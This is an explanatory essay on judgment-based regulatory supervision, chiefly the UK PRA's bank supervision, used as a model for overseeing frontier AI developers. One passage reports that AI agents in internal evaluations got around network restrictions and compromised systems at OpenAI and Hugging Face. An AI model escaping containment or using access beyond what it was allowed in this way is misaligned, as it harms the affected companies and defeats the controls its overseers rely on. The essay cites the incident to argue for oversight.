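# Judgment-based supervision of banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers, and what it implies for frontier AI

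## What judgment-based supervision is and why regulators use it

In judgment-based supervision, government officials with access to a firm's internal information decide case by case what is unsafe and what the firm must change. Bank regulators practise it most fully, and the US agencies that oversee nuclear power plants and aircraft makers use versions of it. Supervised firms must still obey written rules, often a great many, but the outcome depends heavily on what the officials choose to examine and how they interpret it. "Supervisor" refers to both the official and the agency.

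The method developed in banking, and in the United States nobody designed it as a whole. *The Discretion Dilemma* (Natalucci, 2025), which reviews Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta's history of American bank supervision, describes layers of authority that accumulated with each crisis, reform and political compromise. The result is called "institutionalized discretion", meaning that officials use their judgment, but inside institutions that answer to elected government. Britain adopted the method more deliberately. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which began work in April 2013 and is now part of the Bank of England. Six months before the PRA opened, the Bank of England (2012) promised that its approach would be "based on judgement rather than narrowly rules-based".

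### Information rights and discretion

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, divides supervision into two components. The first is information rights, the legal power to obtain documents, data, meetings and interviews without first alleging a breach. Unlike an ordinary investigator, who starts from a suspicion, a supervisor may read internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level when nobody suspects anything. This usually turns up little, but it teaches the supervisor how the firm normally works, and without that knowledge a change for the worse is hard to recognise.

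The other component is discretion, the legal freedom to choose what to examine, how to judge it and whether to act, within a purpose the legislature has set. Wills describes responses ranging from informal guidance, through orders to change a business practice or delay a product, to formal enforcement. A supervisory finding, which is a formal statement that a firm must correct a deficiency, falls somewhere in the middle. Discretion also includes the freedom not to act. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) tells banks that not every breach will lead to enforcement. Its officials consider what a case would achieve, what else they could do, and whether the cost and intrusion would be proportionate.

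Supervisors need both access to information and the discretion to act on it. A right to demand any document is of little use until somebody uses discretion to decide which ones to demand, and an official with full access but no power to require changes cannot prevent an accident. Natalucci warns that discretion, in turn, could become guesswork without good data as lending moves to firms outside the regulated banking system, where data are poor.

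The most intensive regimes also have continuous monitoring and dedicated staff. Supervisors receive information throughout the year from data returns, meetings and spot checks, so a problem is less likely to begin and end between two inspections. Dedicated staff work on one firm for long enough to learn its systems, its habits and who has influence there. They are expensive, so regulators ration them. The PRA, for example, assigns no individual supervisor to its smaller credit unions. Software scans their returns, and officials generally examine a single credit union only when the software raises an alert or some other sign of trouble appears.

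Neither feature requires supervisors to be based at the firm. A nuclear plant has pumps and valves that somebody must inspect in person, but most of a bank's risks appear in records that an official can read elsewhere. Formal assessments do not have to be frequent either. The Prudential Regulation Authority announced with its 2026 priorities that it would move from an annual to a two-year supervisory cycle.

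### Rules, product approval, audit and liability

Fixed rules are the obvious alternative to supervision. A firm can read them in advance, and a court can tell whether the firm complied. But they work less well when the firm knows exactly what the regulator will measure. Suppose a regulator publishes a safety test that measures how much a bank would lose if house prices fell by a third. A bank with many mortgages can improve its score by selling most of them and buying long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank may be no safer, because it has replaced much of its housing risk with interest-rate risk, which the test doesn't measure.

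A supervisor who sees the better score may ask the bank's treasurer what replaced the mortgages, then request figures on the bonds and ask who approved the purchase. The bank cannot prepare for that conversation by studying a published list. This only helps if the supervisor thinks of the question and acts on the answer. Supervisors also use rules and tests, but to try to close the gap that the mortgage-selling bank exploited, the PRA expects banks to follow the spirit of its policies as well as the letter. Rules also depend on their writers foreseeing the hazard, and Wills argues that a rigid rule may soon be out of date in a fast-moving technology.

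Under product approval, a regulator examines a medicine or an aircraft design before sale and looks much less closely afterwards. This suits a hazard that lies in the product itself, provided that the product stays much the same. A bank can take on new risks at any time, so regulators supervise the firm itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a related approach for AI, in which statutes would cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

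Private audit resembles supervision, but an auditor has a narrower role and less power. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, who checks a defined set of records against a standard and gives an opinion but cannot order the firm to change. Supervisors tend to use auditors as an additional source of information. UK law requires the PRA to meet at least once a year with the auditors of every bank that matters to financial stability. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA can also commission a report from a "skilled person", typically a professional services company, on a question it chooses. The PRA treats itself as the end user of the report even when the bank signs the contract with that company. It can commission a report without suspecting wrongdoing.

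Under liability, courts make a firm pay for harm it has caused. The prospect of paying encourages the firm to take care beforehand, without any official having to understand its business. This incentive is weaker when the damage could exceed the firm's assets or when nobody could trace it to one firm. Wills has such cases in mind when he argues that liability may work poorly for risks to society at large, such as the use of AI in weapons development.

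### What discretion costs

Supervision is less predictable than a rulebook. A firm cannot read in advance what will satisfy its supervisor, so it cannot be sure that it complies, and two competent officials may judge the same facts differently. The PRA concedes that its supervisors will sometimes disagree with banks and will sometimes turn out to be wrong. It tries to limit the harm by having staff who do not supervise the bank review the judgments, and by leaving the largest decisions to its most senior people. It also tells banks not to treat the relationship as a negotiation. An over-cautious supervisor can also do harm by blocking a useful product, and that mistake is hard to detect because the product never existed.

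Accountability is also weaker. An outsider can check whether an official applied a rule, but will struggle to check whether a judgment was reasonable, especially when the evidence is confidential. The PRA does not routinely tell the market, or even the bank, how close to failure it thinks a bank is, partly because disclosure could destabilise the bank. That is a good reason, but it leaves the public with little to go on while the judgment still matters. The Financial Services Act 2012 partly remedies this by requiring the PRA to investigate events that suggest a regulatory failure and report on them to the Treasury.

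Another risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Even without bribes, officials who spend years among a firm's staff can absorb its idea of what is normal, and some will hope to work there later. Wills thinks the danger is greatest where firms pay far more than government does. Discretion makes capture harder to spot, because a captured official can leave a question unasked without breaking any rule. To guard against capture, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, lets no inspector stay at one plant for more than seven years. Supervision also creates a security risk, because an agency that holds many firms' secrets is an attractive target for hackers.

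Given these costs, Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. The last condition is the hardest to settle by argument alone, and the best evidence on it is the record of existing regimes.

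### Banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms in the United Kingdom. It promotes their safety and soundness, mainly to protect the financial system as a whole, and says it does not try to prevent every failure. Banks are supervised by the PRA's own officials, who can legally require information, fine the bank, and ban individuals from the industry. The most serious step they can take is to change or remove the permission a firm needs to take deposits.

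According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), at least two of its own employees, called resident inspectors, are stationed at every plant it oversees. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and listen to workers' safety concerns. The company that runs the plant remains responsible for its safety. Resident inspectors have narrower discretion than bank supervisors because they check the plant against the NRC's written regulations. They use judgment mostly to decide where to look and how serious a problem is. The Commission itself holds the final sanction, which is to suspend or revoke a plant's operating licence.

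The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft designs meet US safety standards, and it delegates much of the detailed work to manufacturers through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under an ODA, a company such as Boeing runs a unit of its own employees, known as unit members, who perform certification work for the FAA. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* page, a manufacturer may receive authority to approve design changes in its own products, while a team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the arrangement. The FAA can suspend or end an ODA for any reason. Its most drastic power is control over the certificate that aircraft need to fly commercially.

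Delegation means that a regulator authorizes a firm's own staff to make compliance findings on the regulator's behalf. It differs from the supervision of British banks and American nuclear plants, where government employees judge the firm. At Boeing, company employees called unit members decide on the government's behalf whether Boeing's work meets the standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) requires the company to give unit members enough authority to do this and to protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. The FAA can reserve particular findings for itself and may inspect the company's work and records at any time, but it relies on the unit members' judgment for everything it does not reserve. The FAA used this system to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

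### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. As early as 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) used "frontier" for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The developers' work falls into four activities, which overlap in time.

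A developer starts by training a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, inside a computer program. The developer runs text and other data through the program and automatically adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. The developer then trains the model further on scored tasks, often in simulated settings called environments. Nobody writes the model's abilities line by line, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

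Developers test models by running evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure, for example, how well a model can break into computer systems or whether it refuses dangerous requests. Many evaluations now involve agents, which are models with tools that let them run code or use the internet over many steps without a person directing each one.

Internal use means that a developer's own staff use a model, sometimes before the public knows it exists. Their work with it includes building the next model. A developer can release a model to the public by offering it as a service, which it can still change or withdraw, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot take them back.

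Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe the release of an AI system as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, after others about which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. An official who waited for release would be too late to question those earlier decisions as they were made. Systems can also cause harm before release. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with information rights could have asked about the traffic before then, though they might not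 have. Wills gives being able to see unreleased systems as one of his reasons for supervising AI developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the independent evaluators who examine these companies today can warn of problems but cannot stop anything.

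## How the Prudential Regulation Authority turns a judgment about a bank into a requirement

Before the PRA existed, a single agency, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was responsible for both the safety of British banks and how they treated customers. Its record in the 2008 financial crisis led Parliament to break it up. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, could no longer find willing lenders in 2007, and the government nationalised it in February 2008. HBOS, a much larger bank with heavy lending on commercial property, agreed to a takeover by Lloyds TSB that September, and the government took a stake in both banks a month later.

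### What went wrong at the FSA

In March 2008 the FSA's internal auditors reported that too few people had supervised Northern Rock and that FSA managers had not checked the team's work closely enough. The team had also failed to press the bank's executives about a business model that worked only while markets kept lending. In 2015 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over the FSA's work on the treatment of customers, published a joint report on HBOS that made similar criticisms. The FSA had put few people on the safety of large banks, had relied on HBOS's senior managers to tell it that risks were under control, and had seldom challenged the bank's strategy.

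These failures happened even though the FSA could already demand information and commission section 166 reports from outside experts. It made too little use of these powers. Zelmer (2019), in *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc*, refers to "dangerous inadequacies" in the FSA's regime at the start of the crisis, but also describes how much of that regime the FSA rebuilt before it closed. It began to assess the largest banks continuously, retrained its supervisors and hired technical experts to support them. It also developed more rigorous stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. The PRA therefore inherited a method that was already changing when it opened in April 2013.

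### One supervisory cycle

The Prudential Regulation Authority set out its current method in July 2023. It first sorts banks into four categories by how much damage they could do to the British financial system. A bank in the first category could cause very significant disruption by failing, while one in the fourth could cause almost none by itself. A formula produces a provisional category from the bank's regular data returns, and supervisors then decide whether the result gives a full picture. The PRA reviews the category every year and tells the bank, so the bank knows roughly how much attention to expect.

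Supervisors collect information all year. They read a bank's returns and annual report, and they meet directors and more junior staff. Because they rely heavily on the bank's own figures, the PRA periodically sends inspectors or outside firms to check them. It also inspects particular activities in depth. At a trading desk, for example, officials may question traders, read internal documents and run tests. Sometimes they carry out a horizontal review, which examines one question across several banks and can show that a practice that looked normal at one bank is unusual elsewhere. The PRA may also rely on a bank's own risk and audit departments where it considers them effective. This saves effort, but it brings back some of the dependence on the bank that weakened the FSA's supervision of HBOS.

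The supervisors then assess the bank's business model, asking how the bank makes money, what risks it takes to do so and where its funding comes from. For banks that matter more to the financial system, they also question the assumptions behind the bank's forecasts and make their own projection. If the bank's safeguards cannot reduce a serious risk far enough, the PRA expects the bank to change its plans. For an FSA supervisor, this kind of work would have included asking Northern Rock what it would do if markets stopped lending.

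When PRA supervisors assess governance, they look at whether anybody challenges accepted practices, and whether the risk department has real influence when it disagrees with the people who bring in business. The PRA says it has no "right culture" in mind. Supervisors also assess capital and liquidity. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and most of it is shareholders' money. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay people who want their money back, using cash and assets it can sell quickly. A bank can have plenty of capital and still run out of cash. The bank first makes its own assessment of each, and the supervisors then form a view of how much it needs.

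Throughout the cycle, supervisors also consider whether the bank meets the threshold conditions, the minimum legal requirements it must satisfy at all times to keep its permission to operate. These conditions are broad; for example, a bank must conduct its business prudently, and its managers must have adequate skills and experience. No formula can establish that a bank is prudent, so supervisors must use judgment to apply even the regime's most basic legal test.

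The supervisors bring all this to a Periodic Summary Meeting. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes it as an internal review, so the bank is not there to argue its case. The officials agree on the main risks, the capital and liquidity the bank should hold, and what it must put right. Risk specialists and advisers outside the bank's day-to-day supervision challenge the assessment. The most important decisions about the largest banks go to the Prudential Regulation Committee, which the Governor of the Bank of England chairs. Its other members include the head of the FCA and at least six people appointed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister.

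After the meeting, the PRA writes to the bank's board with its findings. If supervisors find that the bank forecasts its earnings badly, the PRA may tell it to improve its forecasting or may restrict certain payments. If the board has never decided how long a computer failure it could tolerate, the PRA may tell it to set a limit. Banks in the lowest category generally receive a standard letter about problems common to similar firms.

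### Who has to fix the problem

The bank must then assign each main risk and action in the letter to a named senior manager and add the task to that person's written statement of responsibilities. The PRA tells the board when and how it will check the work. It may also ask how success or failure will affect the manager's pay.

This arrangement depends on the Senior Managers Regime, the part of British financial regulation that makes individual executives answerable for defined areas of a firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must both approve a person as fit and proper before they can take up one of these posts. A manager must take reasonable steps to prevent or stop breaches of the rules in their area. The PRA can fine managers who break its conduct rules, criticise them publicly, withdraw its approval or ban them from such posts.

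Without the regime, a finding addressed to a bank as a whole could easily leave no individual responsible for acting on it. But punishment is slow. The Co-operative Bank nearly failed in 2013, and the PRA, acting under earlier rules, did not issue its final enforcement notices against two former executives until January 2016. A manager is more likely to feel immediate pressure from the supervisor's next visit and the board's decision about the manager's bonus.

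### Stages of intervention

The PRA also places each bank on a five-stage scale, the Proactive Intervention Framework, according to how close the bank seems to failure. The stage depends on the risks the bank faces and how well it can manage them, not on its size. The PRA updates its view regularly, so a bank can change stage between Periodic Summary Meetings.

| Stage | The bank's condition | What the authorities may do |
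|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk to its survival | Continue normal supervision |
| 2 | Weaknesses in its finances, governance or risk management | Demand more data and set a deadline for repairs |
| 3 | Significant threats to its safety, which could bring it down unless it acts | Replace directors or managers, limit dividends and bonuses, restrict activities or growth, raise capital or liquidity requirements |
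| 4 | A real risk that it will stop meeting the threshold conditions | Set a timetable for rescue measures, including the sale of assets or of the whole bank |
| 5 | In the process of closure or rescue by the authorities | Use the Bank of England's powers over failing banks, and compensate depositors where necessary |

When a bank changes stage, supervisors must consider what to do, but they choose most of the measures themselves. The scale exists to make them act early. A supervisor who has recorded a bank's move to stage 3 will find it harder to explain to colleagues why nothing else has changed. Because the stage is confidential, outsiders can rarely check whether the PRA moved a bank in time.

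The PRA may commission a Section 166 report to diagnose a problem, follow a known risk as it develops, stop the risk from growing or deal with damage that has already occurred. By 2023 it was using these reports more than before, especially at the most significant banks. The bank pays for the report, so the PRA can get specialist help without employing the specialists, although it still needs staff who can judge whether the report is any good.

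The PRA seeks co-operation first, but it can also impose legally binding requirements. Under Part 4A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can stop or restrict a bank's activities, even if the bank then has to change its business model. Before using these powers, it considers whether the bank would comply without them, how close the bank is to failure, and how that failure would affect the financial system. It doesn't have to exhaust persuasion first, and says it will sometimes use formal powers at an early stage. It normally publishes information about the requirements it imposes, but may withhold it if publication would be unfair or would endanger the bank.

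### From interest-rate risk to £1 billion of capital

Supervisors express their judgment about a bank's capital as a number. The PRA measures capital against risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. If a type of mortgage has a weight of 35%, a loan of £200,000 adds £70,000 to the total.

A bank's minimum capital requirement has two parts. Pillar 1 covers losses from borrower defaults, market movements, and operational failures such as fraud. Banks calculate it by internationally agreed methods, and it comes to 8% of risk-weighted assets. The PRA adds Pillar 2A for risks that Pillar 1 misses or covers only partly, such as a shortfall in the staff pension scheme or a change in interest rates that reduces the value of loans and bonds the bank does not intend to trade.

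The bank in the earlier example improved its score on a housing stress test by selling mortgages and buying long-dated bonds. Suppose it has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a Pillar 2A requirement of 3%, and its supervisors find that it holds £10 billion of these bonds. The bonds would lose about 5% of their value for every one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. The supervisors decide that the bank should be able to withstand a two-point rise, which would cost it £1 billion, so they raise its Pillar 2A requirement by that amount, from 3% to 4% of risk-weighted assets. These figures are invented, and the PRA's actual methods are more elaborate.

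| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 (8%) | £8bn | £8bn |
| Pillar 2A (3%, then 4%) | £3bn | £4bn |
| Minimum capital | £11bn | £12bn |
| Share that must be common equity, at least | £6.19bn | £6.75bn |

Common equity, which consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits, is the highest-quality capital because it absorbs losses while the bank is still operating. At least 56.25% of Pillar 2A must be common equity, so the bank needs at least £562.5 million more of it. The bank may meet the rest of the £1 billion with other instruments, including up to £250 million of long-term debt that absorbs losses if the bank fails.

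The arithmetic is simple once the supervisors have chosen the size of the rise. If they had chosen three points instead of two, the same calculation would have produced £1.5 billion. The bank might reply that such a rise is unlikely, or that it has hedged against one with other trades. The supervisors would have to weigh those arguments, and reasonable people could reach different figures.

Capital is a source of funding, so the bank can lend the extra money out rather than lock it away. If the bank already has enough capital, the new minimum leaves it with less to spare. If it doesn't, it can issue shares or keep profits that it would have paid out as dividends. It can also sell the bonds and ask the PRA to reconsider, or reduce its other lending, which might make the bank safer but leave its customers worse off.

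A bank that rejects the requirement can put its case to the PRA and, if that fails, refer the decision to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. In a supervisory case, the 2000 Act allows the tribunal only to dismiss the challenge or send the decision back for the PRA to reconsider in light of the tribunal's findings, so the tribunal does not choose a capital figure itself. The PRA may make a requirement take effect before a challenge is over only if it reasonably considers this necessary. The bank is therefore protected against an unlawful or badly reasoned decision, but it has much less chance of persuading a court to replace a reasonable estimate with the bank's own.

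### The PRA buffer

Banks must hold Pillar 1 and Pillar 2A capital at all times, and a bank breaches its requirements if losses take its capital below this minimum. Banks also hold buffers above the minimum, which they may use in bad times to absorb losses and keep lending.

Every bank has a combined buffer, whose size is public. Some also have a PRA buffer, which the PRA sets for the individual bank to cover risks and stress losses that the rest of the framework does not. Suppose a stress test suggests that a severe recession would cost the example bank £6 billion of capital, and its combined buffer is £4.5 billion. The PRA could set a PRA buffer of £1.5 billion to cover the difference. With the new £12 billion minimum, the bank would then need £18 billion in total, or 18% of its risk-weighted assets, up from 17% before the supervisors found the bonds.

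The PRA may enlarge this buffer when it judges a bank's governance or risk management to be significantly weak. It can instead give the bank time to fix the weakness and tell it how much capital it may add if the fixes fail. The bank can then save money by improving its management, which is a more direct incentive than a critical letter.

A bank that uses its combined buffer faces automatic limits on dividends, discretionary bonuses and some payments to investors. Using the PRA buffer triggers no automatic limits, and the PRA does not publish the buffer's size. But a bank that falls below the PRA buffer should expect closer supervision and should prepare a plan to restore its capital. If the plan does not satisfy the PRA, the regulator can use section 55M of the 2000 Act to order the bank to raise the capital.

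### The Co-operative Bank

The most detailed public test of this kind of supervision is the case of the Co-operative Bank, which belonged to a customer-owned retail group. In 2009 the bank merged with Britannia, a building society (a mortgage lender owned by its members). By 2013 it was short of capital and close to failure. Jones (2019), in *Co-op Bank report urges independent capital checks on banks*, reports that the shortfall was £1.5 billion and that the bank's bondholders had to cover it.

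The Treasury ordered an independent review of the supervisors' conduct, using its power to do so under the Financial Services Act 2012 for the first time. The PRA appointed Mark Zelmer, a former Bank of Canada official, to carry it out. His review covers May 2008 to November 2013. The PRA was in charge for fewer than eight of those months, so the review is mainly evidence about the FSA, although Zelmer also examined whether the PRA had learned from the case.

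He credits the FSA with seeing the danger early. The stress tests it ran before the merger showed significant potential losses on the two lenders' loans, and the results broadly matched those of later, more sophisticated tests. The FSA still approved the merger. Officials feared that if Britannia failed, depositors would lose confidence in building societies generally, and the officials had no good way to close a failing lender without public money. They regarded a merger with the Co-operative Bank as the best available option for Britannia.

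Their decision may have been right for the financial system, but it put a burden on the bank. If the Co-operative Bank had withdrawn, everybody would have taken it as a verdict on Britannia, and the FSA insisted on narrowing the clauses that would have let the bank pull out. Supervisors also did not check whether the bank had investigated Britannia's loans thoroughly before buying them, and such checks were not standard practice then. Zelmer thinks questions from the supervisors might have helped make up for the bank's weak risk management, though he doubts they would have stopped the merger.

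The FSA then made too little use of what it knew. Many of the bank's commercial property loans carried refinancing risk. A borrower might pay the interest on an office building loan every month, so the loan would look healthy in the bank's reports. But the borrower would need a new loan to repay it when it came due, and a building that had lost value might not secure one. The FSA's indicators tracked current payments and did not show this risk. Supervisors did not examine it in depth until the first quarter of 2012, more than two years after the merger.

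Zelmer gives several reasons for the delay. The supervisors were pursuing many other issues at the bank, which drew their attention away from its loans and capital. They had little specialist help inside the FSA and relied too much on outside work, including a 2010 review of the loans by the accountancy firm PwC and the opinions of the bank's auditor, KPMG. The bank also received fewer supervisory resources than the largest banking groups, although the FSA had placed it in the same high-impact class. These problems resemble those criticised earlier over Northern Rock and HBOS, even though the FSA had begun to reform itself by the time of the delay.

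A smaller episode is more damning because the bank told its supervisors what it was doing. In 2010 it changed how it accounted for spending on a new computer system and stopped deducting that spending from its regulatory capital. The FSA heard about the change in meetings and saw it in the bank's plans, but Zelmer found no sign that anybody questioned it. When the bank later abandoned the system, it had to write off the spending just as its losses on loans were growing. Supervisors had full information and the power to insist on the deductions from the start, but they missed that a half-built computer system would be worth little to a failing bank.

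By the end of the period supervisors were acting more firmly. When the Co-operative Bank tried to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, the FSA stated its concerns early, clearly and in writing. Zelmer thinks it was reasonable for the FSA to let the bid continue, partly because the terms improved for the bank over time. In December 2012, following a recommendation from a Bank of England committee, the FSA also wrote to banks about the money they were setting aside for bad loans. The letters contributed to a sharp increase in the amount the Co-operative Bank set aside. But the bank could not raise capital from outside investors without giving up its status as a wholly mutual-owned business. Zelmer suggests that, before introducing such measures, the PRA should consider how to help firms in that position adjust.

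By 2019 he was satisfied that the authorities had dealt with most of these problems. He still criticised the PRA for giving supervisors little internal guidance on assessing a bank's risks, since most of its written guidance concerned administration. He had trouble obtaining consistent data across banks, and wondered how easily staff could find older records. He also warned that supervision might lose senior attention and resources at the Bank of England during a long calm period, because the Bank's culture focused heavily on macroeconomics. The PRA and the Bank promised to act on his recommendations, according to the Bank of England's *Independent Review of the supervision of the Co-operative (‘Co-op’) Bank published*.

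Zelmer bases his favourable view of the later reforms mainly on the PRA's changed procedures, because his inquiry did not cover other troubled banks. The Chancellor announced the review in November 2013, but it had to wait until the authorities had finished their enforcement cases, and Zelmer's report was not published until March 2019. A public inquiry that reports so late can do little to discipline those who made the mistakes, although later supervisors can still learn from it.

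### The changes of 2026

The PRA began moving firms from annual Periodic Summary Meetings to meetings every two years on 1 March 2026, starting with larger firms. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, a letter to bank chief executives, PRA directors Gerken and Wallis (2026) extend the change to every bank and building society still on an annual cycle. Some firms had already moved, and the directors describe the results as effective. They argue that fixing serious problems takes longer than a year and that fewer meetings leave more time for that work. The change also reduces the burden on banks, in line with the PRA's secondary objective of supporting competitiveness and growth.

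The argument about repairs is plausible, because a bank that needs three years to replace its data systems gains little from a formal letter every twelve months. But the Periodic Summary Meeting is also where people outside the supervisory team test the team's conclusions, and on the new cycle they will do so half as often. The PRA plans to continue regular discussions with larger firms and to meet them at other times when necessary. These contacts may reveal new facts, but they will not necessarily show that a supervisor has misread the existing evidence. Gerken and Wallis cite no figures on how the longer cycle affected the banks that had already adopted it.

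The PRA is also recalculating individual Pillar 2 requirements during 2026, because most of Basel 3.1, a new set of international standards, will take effect in Britain on 1 January 2027 and change banks' risk-weighted assets. If the new rules raised the example bank's risk-weighted assets from £100 billion to £110 billion, its 4% Pillar 2A requirement would grow from £4 billion to £4.4 billion, even though the bank would own the same bonds and face the same risk. Lowering the percentage to about 3.6% would keep the requirement at £4 billion.

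The methods behind Pillar 2A will change on the same day. Many banks calculate credit risk with standard weights, while others have permission to use their own models. Supervisors have compared the standard weights with benchmarks, which are averages from banks that use models, and by February 2022 they had reduced the Pillar 2A requirements of 42 firms that used standard weights. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS15/26* (2026), a policy statement published in May, abolishes the benchmarks on the ground that Basel 3.1 will make the standard weights more accurate. Eight respondents to the consultation wanted to keep the benchmarks, several because the benchmarks helped them assess their own risks, and four supported the change.

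In place of the benchmarks, the PRA will apply set methods to two kinds of lending for which it thinks the standard weights are often too low. One is lending to foreign governments, central banks, and regional and local authorities. If a bank has lent £10 billion to a foreign government with a middling credit rating, the PRA will generally give the loan a weight of at least 5%, even where Pillar 1 allows zero. That adds £500 million to the assets the PRA takes into account, which at the 8% rate would mean £40 million of capital. The other is consumer credit that has not been drawn and that the bank may cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. The standard rules count only 10% of it as lending. The PRA found that banks using their own models had capital requirements that were on average 23% higher for similar credit.

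These methods make part of Pillar 2A more predictable and leave less to the individual supervisor. One respondent worried that they would weaken the principle that a bank should first assess its own risks. The PRA's proposal still allows a bank with robust evidence to use a different figure for consumer credit, provided it does not go below the standard 10%. The PRA also dropped a plan to expect banks to use scenarios when they assess their more unusual credit risks, and gave them more freedom in how they assess those risks. Small domestic lenders that choose a simpler regime are largely exempt from the credit-risk changes. The PRA intends to consult in 2027 on a more thorough review of some individual methods.

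## Whether bank supervisors change what banks do: the studies and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Governments seldom investigate banks that stay sound, so inquiries like the one into the Co-operative Bank reveal little about how many failures supervisors prevent. A simple comparison of closely supervised banks with others could make supervision appear to cause failures, because supervisors spend most of their time on the banks that worry them. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which supervision differed for reasons unrelated to risk.

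### A district that lost its supervisors

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found one in the American savings and loan industry. These associations took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers, and regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas had its office in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had lobbied for the office since the 1950s, and the office moved to Dallas in September 1983.

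The move was hasty and the relocation terms were poor. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. These two shared almost 500 associations, while a normal load later in the decade was no more than three per supervisor. Rebuilding the staff took so long that in early 1986 the other eleven districts agreed to lend 250 people for a six-week blitz.

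The case is especially relevant to judgment-based supervision because this industry had separate staff for checking compliance and for exercising judgment. Examiners worked for the national board in Washington. They checked associations' accounts for rule violations but could not ask for corrections. Supervisors worked for the regional banks, where they assessed the quality of loans and managers and pressed boards to change course. The district lost nearly all its supervisors in the move, which also disrupted the examiners' work. Examinations per association fell by 28%, and many were cut to part of a day. The study therefore measures the effect of losing some compliance checks as well as most of the judgment-based supervision.

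Because the written rules stayed the same, Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally chartered associations in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move, using about 17,000 financial reports from December 1981 to June 1985. For example, if risky investments had risen by six percentage points of assets in the district and by two elsewhere, they would have attributed the four-point difference to the loss of oversight. Their measure of risky investments combined commercial property loans, loans for land and construction, and investments in subsidiaries that could do things the associations themselves could not. Congress had only recently opened these markets to the industry, and most managers had little experience of them.

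Such investments made up 9.8% of assets at the average association in the district at the end of 1982. After the move, their share rose by 3.3 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical controls. By the end of 1985 the difference was more than 7 points. Capital in the industry averaged only about 3.5% of assets by then, so losing half the value of 7 points' worth of extra loans would have wiped out an average association's capital. The gap stopped widening when the borrowed staff arrived.

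The associations also grew 15% to 21% more than those in other districts. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they relied more on items such as goodwill, which cannot absorb losses as shareholders' money can. Without those items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to the others. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk led to about 24 more failures, which cost the deposit insurer $5.4 billion.

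The obvious alternative explanation is oil, which dominated parts of the Texas and Louisiana economies. But a comparison of Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil, still showed an effect of about five points. Commercial banks in the same district could make the same kinds of property loan but answered to different supervisors, and they showed no significant increase.

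Manela (2018), in slides on *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, called the evidence convincing but noted that a district that large could have suffered other shocks. He suggested comparing lenders close to the district's borders. He also proposed using state-chartered associations as the comparison group, but many of those had lost the same supervisors, so the comparison would have been poor. He also worried that managers of nearly bankrupt associations might have been gambling to survive. The paper found no larger effect at associations with less capital, which partly answers that worry.

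The figures for failures and their cost are less reliable, because Kandrac and Schlusche did not derive them from the same before-and-after comparison. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same main conclusions. But the district lost almost all its supervisory staff, so its experience provides little evidence about whether adding a tenth supervisor to a team of nine makes much difference.

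### Extra attention and tougher judges

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examines more ordinary differences in supervisory attention. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country into twelve districts and gives extra supervisory attention to the largest banks in each. A bank can therefore rank in the top five of its district while a bank of the same size, in a district with larger banks, does not. The paper uses confidential supervisory data to match top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower.

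Hirtle and her colleagues found that the top-ranked banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They found no sign that these banks grew more slowly or earned less, although banks often complain that intrusive supervision costs them business. The study's weakness is its matching, because the biggest bank in a region may have customers or a local standing that a bank of equal size elsewhere lacks, and no set of financial ratios will fully capture the difference.

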